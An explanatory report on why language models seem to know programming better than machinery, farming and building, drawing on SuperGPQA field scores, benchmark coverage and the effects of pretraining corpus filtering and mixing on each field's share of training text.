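# Why Language Models Know Programming Better Than Mechanical, Agricultural and Construction Work

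## What it means for a language model to know a field

Large language models learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. By many accounts they are strong at programming but weaker, and overconfident, in practical fields such as machinery, farming and building. For example, what round(2.5) returns in Python and what fire rating a door needs in a wall that must resist fire for one hour look like equally simple questions, each with one published number as its answer. If these accounts are right, a model will answer the Python question correctly more often, and its wrong answers about doors will sound as certain as its right answers about Python. How large the difference is, if it exists, depends on the field, the test and the model.

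*r82051* (Dickinson, 2010), a revision to Python's release notes, records that round() now rounds exact halves to the nearest even result, whereas older versions rounded them away from zero. The official documentation, which Storchaka (2018) quoted in reply to a bug report, gives 0 for round(0.5) and 2 for round(1.5).

The door question, as worded, has several right answers. The table of door ratings in the International Code Council's *Chapter 7 Fire and Smoke Protection Features*, part of the 2021 International Building Code, gives different ratings for doors in different types of one-hour wall. A door needs a rating of one hour if the wall encloses an exit stairway, 45 minutes if the wall is another kind of fire barrier, and 20 minutes if it is a corridor wall. A model that answers "45 minutes" may be repeating the correct rating for a different wall.

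Programming questions have hidden context too. In *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a thread on the Python developers' mailing list, a participant objected that other languages round differently and demonstrated it by running one line of JavaScript, which returned 3. Anyone who doubts an answer about Python can likewise check it in seconds by running code. There is no equally quick check for the door. A furnace test can establish that a particular door holds for 20 minutes, but the rating the building needs depends on the law and on where the door stands.

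### How a model acquires knowledge

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. The model contains no list of facts that someone could read. Researchers say a model knows a fact when it answers questions about that fact correctly, and the word "know" means no more than that.

Most of the adjustment to a model's weights happens in pretraining. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns, and split it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word; Anthropic's *Glossary*, from the developer of the Claude models, gives its length as about 3.5 English characters. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty equal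 to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a page reads "this apartment door needs a fire rating of 20 minutes". The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave "20" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model. The penalty falls when the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true, and training stores facts in the weights because they help with that prediction.

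Developers use a quality filter, a program that scores web pages and selects which ones enter the corpus. In the common design that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, the filter is trained to recognise documents that resemble a chosen high-quality set, and it keeps the best-scoring fraction of the crawl. "Quality" has a narrow meaning in this work. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document is for pretraining, which is different from the document's merit.

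A base model continues text fluently but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of example requests with good responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has, and adds little capability. After this training, a model may therefore give polished answers about a thinly documented field without having learned more about it. Developers can also fine-tune a model on material from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images, to try to improve its performance there (*International AI Safety Report*).

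The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer is given a score, called its reward, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward, E[R(x)], where x is an answer drawn from the model and R(x) is its reward. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, usually through a second model trained to imitate those preferences. They can also come from a program, such as a unit test or a simulation, that checks the output automatically.

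Developers tend to prefer automatic checks where they can get them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set in which a program could check every task unambiguously, which avoided the noise a learned scorer could add. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using objective checks where they exist and a learned scorer for requests with no clear right answer. A door rating with a known answer could be checked automatically, since a program can compare two numbers. The difference between programming and physical work grows with larger tasks, because a test suite can run a program that nobody has written before, whereas a new spraying plan for an orchard has to wait for the season to be tested.

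### How researchers test for knowledge

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave the name "closed-book question answering" to a test in which a model must answer from memory, without search or documents. The alternative is retrieval, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A model given the right page of the building code does not need to have memorised the door table.

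A model that can look things up still needs stored knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out that a model must understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently. A model that fails to connect an apartment's entry door with the building code's term "fire partition" may well fetch the wrong table row. It can also fetch the right row and misread it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates these failures into factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or the instructions.

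According to the same paper, strict string matching can mark a valid answer wrong because the answer key lacks that wording. Practical fields are prone to this problem. For example, the code's table has "1/3" in a column of hours, but most people in the trade would write "20 minutes".

Jackson and colleagues sort answers into four grades: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, c / (c + p + i + a). The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and asks what the model did with the rest:

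hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 5 partially and 30 wrongly, and declines 25, its accuracy is 40 percent. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 60 questions it did not answer correctly. A second model that answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has half the accuracy, but its hallucination rate is only 10 percent (8 of 80). The hallucination rate is therefore different from the chance that an attempted answer is wrong, which is 30 in 75 for the first model and 8 in 28 for the second.

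Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also counts replies that express high uncertainty or point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without a caveat. By that standard, "Which kind of wall?" is an abstention, and it is also the best reply to the door question. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, distinguishes several grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model may lack confidence, or a reply may conflict with human values. The first two matter most for practical fields.

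Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence in each, about 80 should be correct. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets only 30 of 100 answers right knows little, but it is well calibrated if it reports 30 percent confidence in each.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses "long tail" for information that appears rarely, or only once, on the web, so long-tail knowledge consists of facts that appear rarely in the pretraining corpus. The paper measures rarity by counting relevant documents, which are those that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, the relevant document count is the number of documents that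 mention both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate because a document can mention both without stating the fact. It also works better for people and cities than for figures in a table, because the counting software looks for named things.

### Four senses of knowing a field

Knowing a field, such as programming, agronomy or structural engineering, can mean at least four things. The narrowest is recalling facts. iDigHardware (2022), a website about door hardware, explains that a fire door usually needs a lower rating than its wall because there is less to burn beside a door. For a door in a 60-minute wall, that explains why the rating is below 60 minutes, but not why it is 20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses arbitrary facts like this, such as birthdays, and contrasts them with spelling, where a model can learn a pattern. Programming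 also has facts that are partly arbitrary, such as how Python rounds 2.5.

Calculating from principles is a different ability. A common estimate of the torque needed to tighten a bolt is T = K × d × F, where d is the bolt's diameter, F the clamping force and K a factor for friction. For a 10-millimetre bolt, a force of 20,000 newtons and a K of 0.2, the torque is 40 newton-metres. If the thread is oiled and K drops to 0.15, the torque falls to 30. A model that wrongly assumes a dry thread can do the arithmetic correctly and still give a torque that is a third too high. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between direct knowledge, which a model can produce at once, and deliberative knowledge, which it reaches only by writing out intermediate steps.

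Knowing a field also includes being able to read its drawings and images. A floor plan shows which wall a door is in, and a photograph of a leaf may show which disease a grower has to treat. The model has to interpret the image correctly before it can apply its other knowledge. If it mistakes a one-hour stair enclosure for a corridor, it will specify a 20-minute fire door where the code requires a 60-minute one, even if it remembers the code's table of door ratings perfectly.

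In the broadest sense, knowing a field means being able to carry out a whole task. For an apartment entry door, iDigHardware works through five steps: find the row for residential buildings in the corridor table, check whether the corridor serves more than ten people, identify the type of sprinkler system, read off the wall's rating, and look up the door rating for that type of wall in a second table. Some mistakes do no harm, since a half-hour and a one-hour corridor wall both lead to a 20-minute door, but mistaking the type of wall leads to the wrong door rating. If a model got each of five essential steps right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole task correctly only 77 percent of the time.

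Whole tasks also require tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but have not written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes this knowledge as a substantial part of expertise in manufacturing and other fields, but also proposes that models could extract some of it from records of experts' decisions. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that even with written instructions, people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret them and adapt them to real conditions.

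A model can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. This unevenness is probably harder to see in programming than in most fields, because programming's facts, designs and finished products are largely text, and a computer can run the result. A high score on a written exam is weaker evidence of practical ability in engineering, such as reading a drawing or planning a repair, than in programming.

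### Candidate causes of a gap

Cooper and colleagues also sort the knowledge that lies outside a model by where someone would have to go for it: to existing documents, to experts who have never written it down, or to a new experiment. What falls where depends on the model, since a fact that one model has learned is for another still only in a document. If models do know practical fields less well than programming, five causes are plausible:

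- People have written little text about the field, or about the particular fact, so the model meets it rarely in pretraining.
- The text exists but is not public, because it sits in manuals, standards or company records that developers cannot collect.
- No automatic checking is available, so developers cannot score millions of practice answers by program as they can with code.
- Practitioners hold the knowledge as tacit skill and have never written it down.
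- The right answer varies by place, with local law, climate, soil or equipment, so that a true statement from one place is an error in another.

These causes would have different effects. If the cause is scarce text, models should also do poorly with obscure programming libraries. If the text exists but isn't public, giving the model the missing manual should close much of the gap. If the cause is local variation, naming the place in the question should help, provided the model has learned the local rule. If the cause is a shortage of automatic checks, the gap should be larger on long tasks than on recalling single facts.

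The door example is evidence against a single cause. Anyone can read the table on the International Code Council's website, so secrecy does not explain a wrong answer. Local differences might, because some cities delete rows and add footnotes when they adopt the table. When a reader asked iDigHardware about replacing parts on 75-year-old apartment doors, the site advised asking the fire marshal. Software also depends on unwritten knowledge. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) notes that context an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect its results, and that when no one records the reasons behind a program's design, its maintainers fall back on the project's oral history.

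## How large the gap between fields is and how it is measured

Measuring the gap between fields requires giving the same models one test, under the same conditions, with questions from many fields. *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao et al., 2025) comes closest to this, with 26,529 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They cover 13 disciplines, divided into 72 fields and 285 subfields, with at least 50 questions in each subfield. Questions have 9.67 options on average, so random guessing scores about 10 percent.

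Experts, who held a PhD or were working towards one, chose the sources and favoured textbook problems with worked solutions. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the problems into English where necessary, rewrote them as multiple-choice questions and made up the wrong options. They also added missing local context, such as the country whose law a question was about. Early in the project the students had picked sources too, but the experts found many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable. Exercise websites were a particular problem because several models reproduced the sites' wrong answers with the same faulty working, which suggests that the models had memorised them.

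Filtering took three steps. Predefined rules caught formatting faults. Language models then answered and tagged the remaining questions, and those that needed an image were excluded. Experts reviewed suspicious questions, such as those on which several models chose the same wrong option. The experts could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes on each question. Du and colleagues also reduced the number of easy questions, judging ease by how often models answered correctly.

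### Scores by discipline

The table shows the results of two models from the original evaluation in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored highest overall, at 61.8 percent. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. GPT-4o, tested in OpenAI's November 2024 version, is a chat model without that training.

| Discipline | Questions | Need calculation (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
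|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 143 | 2.1 | 67.1 | 54.6 |
| Economics | 873 | 20.5 | 66.1 | 46.7 |
| Law | 656 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 53.8 |
| Science | 9,838 | 66.3 | 63.7 | 40.7 |
| Philosophy | 347 | 0.3 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 42.8 |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3.3 | 59.9 | 52.5 |
| Management | 501 | 3.8 | 57.1 | 47.3 |
| Military science | 205 | 3.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| History | 674 | 1.0 | 55.2 | 52.5 |
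| Education | 484 | 0.4 | 54.8 | 50.0 |
| Agriculture | 485 | 1.4 | 54.4 | 42.3 |
| Literature and arts | 1,676 | 0.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.7 points lower in agriculture than in engineering. It scored lowest in literature and arts, so low scores are not limited to practical work. Du and colleagues averaged the scores of the ten best models in each discipline, and the same two disciplines had the lowest averages, with 46.9 percent in literature and arts and 47.0 percent in agriculture, compared with 53.9 percent in engineering.

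Could the 8.7 points be luck? A different selection of 485 agriculture questions would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the result on an unlimited supply of similar questions, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for agriculture is √(0.544 × 0.456 / 485), or about 2.3 points. For engineering, with 7,892 questions, it is about 0.5. The standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 0.5²), still about 2.3, because nearly all of it comes from the smaller agriculture sample. The observed difference is 3.7 times as large, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 13 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large. The formula treats every question as an independent draw, but many questions come from the same textbooks, so the true uncertainty is somewhat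 greater.

### Programming against the practical fields

Comparing agriculture with engineering does not show how well models know programming, because computer science is only one of the fields within engineering. It supplies 763 of the discipline's questions, just under a tenth, and without them DeepSeek-R1's engineering score would fall only from 63.1 to 62.9 percent. The useful comparison is between individual fields rather than whole disciplines.

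| Field | Questions | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineering | 176 | 69.3 | 3.5 |
| Computer science | 763 | 65.0 | 1.7 |
| Civil engineering | 358 | 56.1 | 2.6 |
| Mechanics | 908 | 54.2 | 1.7 |
| Crop science | 145 | 50.3 | 4.2 |

Scores in computer science are about 9 points higher than in civil engineering and 15 points higher than in crop science, and both differences are around three times their standard errors. Contrary to the common account, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4 points higher in mechanical engineering than in computer science, although a difference that small on 176 questions could easily be chance.

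The measured gap depends heavily on how fields are defined. Du and colleagues limit mechanical engineering to manufacturing automation and mechatronics. They put rigid-body and solid mechanics, which any mechanical engineer studies, in a separate field called mechanics. If the two fields are pooled, DeepSeek-R1 scores 56.6 percent on their 1,084 questions, well below its score in computer science. Farming is similarly split, with agricultural engineering counted as engineering. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70 percent in the farm mechanisation subfield of agricultural engineering, 20 points higher than in crop science.

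Computer science includes networks, databases and operating systems as well as programming. In the subfield closest to programming, advanced programming languages, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74 percent and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 82 percent. In structural engineering, o1 scored 43.9 percent, 38 points lower than its score in advanced programming languages. But each of these two subfields has fewer than 60 questions, and among 285 subfields, some of the highest and lowest scores will be due in large part to chance.

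### Scores since 2025

Models have since improved well beyond these figures. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus ranked first on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, with 71.6 percent overall. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low reasoning setting correctly answered 71.4 percent of 1,200 questions labeled "hard" (Kassis 2026, *Scientific Agents*). DeepSeek-R1 had scored 56.9 percent on the full set of hard questions.

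This progress is hardly evidence about models' knowledge of farming, because only seven of the roughly 7,050 hard questions in SuperGPQA are about agriculture, while science and engineering make up 95 percent.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has newer results that cover every field. It drew 50 questions from each of the 72 fields and collected 80 answers per question. OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, averaged 45.0 percent. Its field scores ranged from 21.3 percent in aquaculture, about twice the score expected from guessing, to 76.8 percent in mathematics. Collecting 80 answers per question removes most of the chance variation in the model's answers, but field scores still depend on which questions were drawn. With 50 questions, a field's standard error can be as high as 6 points, which is much too small to explain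 a range of 55 points. The range may be narrower for the leading models of 2026, which score far higher than gpt-oss, a 2025 model.

### What distorts the comparison

Agriculture and engineering questions test different abilities. More than half of the engineering questions need calculation or formal reasoning, compared with 1.4 percent of the agriculture questions. Agriculture questions are also shorter, averaging 27 tokens compared with 67 in engineering. Most agriculture questions therefore test recall, whereas engineering questions often supply the data and require the model to work out the result.

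This seems to matter a great deal, because GPT-4o scored almost the same in agriculture (42.3 percent) as in engineering (42.8). The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did better in agriculture (29.3 percent) than in engineering (23.6). Much of DeepSeek-R1's 8.7-point gap may therefore come from its training in working problems out rather than from thin knowledge of farming. However, DeepSeek's chat model V3 already had a gap of 6 points. Calculation also cannot be the whole explanation, because law and philosophy need even less of it than agriculture, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.2 and 63.1 percent in them.

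Adjusting for difficulty, by contrast, widens the gap between agriculture and engineering. In the benchmark, 53 percent of agriculture questions are labeled easy and 1 percent hard, compared with 25 percent easy and 31 percent hard in engineering. If DeepSeek-R1 had matched its overall average at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 63.5 percent in agriculture and 61.5 percent in engineering. It actually scored 54.4 and 63.1 percent, so the gap grows from 8.7 points to 10.7 after the adjustment. However, the labels are based partly on how often models answered correctly, which makes the adjustment partly circular.

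The filtering has a similar flaw, because removing easy questions can shrink the gap between fields. Suppose models can answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions about programming and 700 of 1,000 about farming, a gap of 20 points. Deleting the questions that every model gets right removes 800 in programming and 500 in farming. The models can then answer 100 of the remaining 200 programming questions and 200 of the remaining 500 farming questions, a gap of 10 points. These numbers are invented, but Du and colleagues started from a similar number of reference books for each subfield and found that science and engineering yielded more questions that met their standards, so the filter evidently did not act equally on all fields. The filtering also used DeepSeek-R1 and several of the other models being tested.

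Many of the questions come from Chinese textbooks, and Du and colleagues suspect this partly explains why models from Chinese companies did well. The agriculture scores are consistent with this, since ByteDance's chat model Doubao 1.5 Pro was 5 points behind o1 overall but level with it in agriculture, at 50.9 percent. ByteDance's research group also helped build the benchmark. Crops, soils and building rules differ between countries much more than sorting algorithms do, so a textbook's origin probably matters more in the practical fields. An American model's low score in crop science might partly reflect weakness in Chinese agronomy.

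Multiple-choice questions also differ from practical work. In a multiple-choice version of the fire-door question, the options would already include the right rating, and the model could not ask which kind of wall the door is in. Because the benchmark excludes images, it cannot test whether a model can read a floor plan or recognise a diseased leaf. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes LPFQA, a test that is closer to practical work because its questions come from professional technical forums. It has 502 questions across 20 fields, or about 25 per field, so each field's score has a standard error of around 10 points, which is too large to rank the fields.

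Technical failures can affect scores more than all of this. When Kassis ran the hard questions with a short instruction, the connection to the model often failed, and the model answered only 54.0 percent of the questions correctly on the first attempt. Repeated calls to recover the missing answers raised accuracy to 71.4 percent. Counting the failures as errors would have understated the model's knowledge by 17 percentage points, twice the gap between agriculture and engineering.

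The wording of the instruction matters less. Naming the subfield raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from 40.8 to 41.9 percent. When Kassis gave Gemini a long profile of the relevant profession, including its usual methods and pitfalls, the score rose from 71.4 to 72.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Models apparently miss these questions for reasons other than failing to recognize the field.

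Some published comparisons cannot be used to rank fields. On the results page for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues normalise the scores within each field, so the best model in each field appears in green and the worst in red. If the best model scored 60 in programming and the best in farming scored 20, both would be the same green. The colours help readers choose a model for a given field, but they don't show whether models are better at programming than at farming.

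### Which fields the 2026 benchmarks cover

Tests of language models also cover programming much more than the other three fields. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, which publishes the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, listed 27 tests besides its composite indexes. Five were about writing code or running computer systems, and others were specific to law, medical records, banking and telecoms support. None was specific to machinery, farming or building.

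The company's main ranking combines ten of these tests. Terminal-Bench v2.1 has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration and related work, and SciCode has 288 scientific programming problems. CritPt covers research physics. Practical work could appear in GDPval-AA v2, which draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. But that test rates models by comparing their outputs with each other, so the rating shows which model is better but not whether either model's work would satisfy a site engineer.

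AA-Omniscience, also among the ten, makes software engineering one of its six main subject areas and breaks those results down by programming language. All other engineering shares a single area with science and mathematics, so the headline results do not separate structural engineering from chemistry.

Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge with 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published it in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

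Specialist tests for the practical fields exist but are easy to miss. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests in eight disciplines. Its engineering chapter covers industrial, software and systems engineering. Agriculture and civil engineering have no headings of their own, and urban planning is listed under the humanities. A developer who follows only the prominent benchmarks would probably notice quickly if a model got worse at programming, but might not notice at all if it got worse at agronomy.

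### What a fair comparison would need

Equal scores in two fields mean little if one set of questions is harder than the other. The remedy is to match the questions on difficulty, using estimates that have to come from people. If the estimates came from models that generally knew little about farming, the farming questions would look hard, and matching would remove the gap the test was meant to find.

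On GPQA Diamond, an older set of 198 science questions, experts with PhDs score 65 percent and skilled people from outside the field score 34 percent, even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. Together, these scores indicate how hard the questions are and how much of that difficulty is specialist knowledge. However, the set is no longer useful for measuring gaps between fields, because GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent, and its roughly seven mistakes are too few to divide among fields.

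For programming and crop science, a tester would ask working programmers and working agronomists to answer the questions in their own field, and record the share h of them who got each question right. The model's results could then be fitted to

log-odds(model is right) = a + b × log-odds(h)

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), b is the same for both fields, and a is estimated separately for each. The difference between the two values of a is the gap at equal human difficulty. If a model scores 85 percent in programming and 60 in crop science, and the practitioners' averages are also 85 and 60, there is little sign of a gap in this sense. If the agronomists had averaged 85 as well, the model would be clearly weaker in their field.

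The necessary data on models is already public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* page records whether each of 49 models answered each of the 26,529 questions correctly. Collecting the human data would be expensive, and the two groups of practitioners would have to be equally expert, which is hard to ensure. A PhD is a reasonable sign of expertise in physics but a poor one in bricklaying. An agricultural adviser who knows the soils of Iowa may do badly on questions about rice in southern China, which would make those questions look harder than they are.

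The questions in each field would also need a similar mix of recall, calculation and reading of drawings, and no model under test should help select them. Where the answer depends on the place, the question should name the place. Models should be free to decline to answer, and the tester should publish raw scores. A tester needs about 1,500 questions in each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two fields where models score around 60 percent. SuperGPQA has only 145 questions in crop science.

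## How much training text each field supplies

If models know less about farming or building than about programming, the simplest explanation is that they were trained on less text about those fields. This is hard to check directly because companies rarely disclose what is in their training data. The best evidence comes from research groups that publish their corpora and the rules used to make them. Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages collected over 18 years.

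### From crawl to corpus

Most pages in the web archive are never used to train a model. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248.4 billion pages and kept 23.6 billion, which contain about 24 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a stricter process that reduced 252.6 billion pages to 9.7 billion. These totals cover the whole web, so we can only infer how most processing steps affect a particular field.

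The first step extracts the text from each page but not the images. A page that explains how to route a drive belt "as shown below" loses its most useful part, the picture. Extraction can also scramble tables. Program code is already text, so it usually comes through, though not always intact. *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan et al., 2026) mentions code mixed with corrupted symbols as a typical fault of computer science pages.

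Removing duplicates has a larger effect. In the Olmo 3 process, 67 percent of the pages that had passed the basic filters were exact copies, and 23 percent of the remainder were near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers or footers. If fifty dealers repeat a pump manufacturer's specification word for word, perhaps one page is kept, whereas all fifty are kept if fifty programmers explain the same error message in their own words. But people copy a lot of programming text too, and neither project measured which field loses more.

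Both projects keep only English, apart from some pages with code or mathematics. In Essential-Web, the language filter removed 50.8 percent of the pages left after deduplication. This filter probably removes more of the text on practical fields than on programming, because farmers and builders mostly write in the local language, while programmers in many countries publish in English. Commercial models train on many languages, so they should lose less text to language filtering.

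Essential-Web's remaining rules explicitly favour programming. Every page must have at least 50 words and not repeat itself too much. Further rules reject a page if more than 60 percent of its words contain no letters, or if a classifier gives it a low score for English. Pages that score above 0.3 for code or mathematics skip these further rules. The exemption is reasonable because code is full of symbols and would often fail. A table of seed rates or bolt torques is necessarily full of numbers, but it has no exemption. The exemption also covers the English rule, so a Japanese page with enough code can pass where one about growing rice would be rejected.

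Olmo 3 applies a similar rule to its separate collection of PDF documents, dropping any that are more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers. This rule and a second check for other languages cut the collection from 148 million documents to 108 million. Many product data sheets, tables of beam spans and records of crop trials would exceed the table or number limit.

### How quality filters change the balance

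The effect of quality filters on each topic is known. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens, which had already undergone basic filtering and deduplication, into 24 topics. They used a large language model to label sample pages, then trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier matched 93.5 percent of the large model's confident labels.

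Wettig and colleagues then applied two widely used quality filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how a language model would rate a page's educational value. The DCLM filter favours pages whose words and word pairs resemble those in a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each topic's share of the tokens before and after filtering.

| Topic | Before filtering (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM (%) |
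|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

The industrial topic combines farming, manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. Before filtering, there was only 1.3 times as much text about software development as about all of these together. The DCLM filter raised the ratio to 6. FineWeb-Edu increased both shares but raised the ratio only to 1.5. A model developer's choice of filter can therefore matter more than what people have published.

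The change in a field's share of the corpus understates how much of its text was lost, because each filter kept only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. DCLM reduced software development text from about 4.4 billion tokens to 1.4 billion, keeping about a third, and industrial text from 3.4 billion to 0.24 billion, keeping about a fourteenth. FineWeb-Edu kept about a quarter of the software text and a fifth of the industrial text.

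The kind of page each field produces may be part of the reason. Wettig and colleagues also sorted pages by format, and found that DCLM cut product pages from 11.5 to 2.8 percent of the corpus. Customer support pages, which include troubleshooting guides, fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. Technical documentation, which includes source code and developer guides, rose from 0.6 to 1.6 percent, and question-and-answer forums rose from 0.8 to 2.6 percent. Industrial companies probably publish a lot of product pages, but an advertisement for pumps teaches a model little about pumps, so some of the lost text would have been of little use. Product pages can't be the whole explanation, because FineWeb-Edu also cut them, to 4.1 percent, and still increased the industrial share.

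Practical text also appears under other topics. Home and hobbies includes home improvement, gardening and appliances, and transportation includes cars, rail and aviation. Adding both to the industrial topic gives 10.3 percent of the unfiltered corpus, almost five times the share of software development. After DCLM filtering, the total is 5.0 percent, about the same as software development. This total includes a lot of irrelevant text, such as pages about toys, pets and taxis, but leaves out engineering, which Wettig and colleagues put under science and technology. Both filters increased that topic's share, so filtering may increase the share of text on the theory of structures while reducing the share of advice on repairing a roof.

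Not all quality ratings favour computing, either. Mi and colleagues studied the academic pages in Nemotron-CC, a corpus whose makers combined several quality classifiers into one score. Computer science had 139 billion tokens and a group called "other STEM" had 304 billion, with 23 percent of each rated high quality. "Other STEM" includes engineering, agriculture, manufacturing and construction, but also physics, chemistry and biology, so high ratings for the natural sciences could offset low ones for farming.

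Developers use quality filters because the filters improve average results. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, small models averaged 51.6 percent on nine tests after training on unfiltered text, 54.2 percent with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 55.1 percent with the DCLM filter. None of the nine is a test of farming, machinery or construction.

Developers can also repair poor pages instead of discarding them. Mi and colleagues had a language model clean 672 billion tokens of academic pages, using separate instructions for each subject and quality level. The cleaned text raised a small model's average on 18 tests by 3.96 points compared with the raw text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) instead uses labels for subject and quality to recover useful pages from the low-rated part of the web.

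### Counting pages with a library scheme

Hojel and colleagues classified every page in Essential-Web more finely than 24 topics allow, using a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal System, which many libraries use to shelve books. In a sample of 104.6 million pages, 7.5 percent had codes for computer science and software, compared with 0.5 percent for mathematics.

That is more than three times the 2.2 percent that Wettig and colleagues found for software development, but the two figures are compatible. The library codes cover computing in general, while Wettig and colleagues have separate topics for using software (2.7 percent) and for hardware (2.1 percent). Their three computing topics total 7.0 percent. Page counts and token counts also differ because some pages are much longer than others.

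In the same scheme, engineering is code 62, agriculture 63 and building 69. The labels are public, so anyone with enough storage could count the pages under each code and settle much of the uncertainty about the industrial topic. Hojel and colleagues used the labels to make specialised collections for mathematics, programming, medicine and STEM. The STEM filter accepts engineering, medicine, computing and the natural sciences, but not codes 63 or 69. It requires two accepted codes, so it would reject a page labelled as botany and agriculture. Further training on this collection would improve a model's knowledge of engineering but add little about farming or building.

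### Mixing, and the addition of source code

After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Olmo 3 ranks pages by quality within each topic, which prevents the quality score from settling the balance between topics. Its developers find the balance by experiment instead. They train many small models on different mixes, test each one, and fit a formula that predicts how well any other mix would do. *Olmix* (2026) sets out the method in detail. It chooses the shares q₁, q₂ and so on to minimise

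(1/n) × (f₁(q) + f₂(q) + … + fₙ(q)), subject to qⱼ ≤ k × Nⱼ / R

Here fᵢ(q) is the model's error on test task i, and Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j. R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the number of times developers allow a text to be repeated. The average gives every task equal weight. If no task concerns farming, text about farming matters only to the extent that it lowers the model's error on other tasks.

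Wettig and colleagues used a similar method and found that the recommended mix of training text depends strongly on the choice of test. When they optimised for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the share of science and technology rose from 4.1 to 26.3 percent, software development nearly doubled to 4.1 percent, and the industrial share fell by half to 0.8 percent. When they optimised for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, home and hobbies rose from 5.9 to 16.5 percent. These recommendations come from very small models and are sensitive to noise. Still, they suggest that the shortage of prominent tests in the practical fields can also reduce the amount of practical text in new models' training data.

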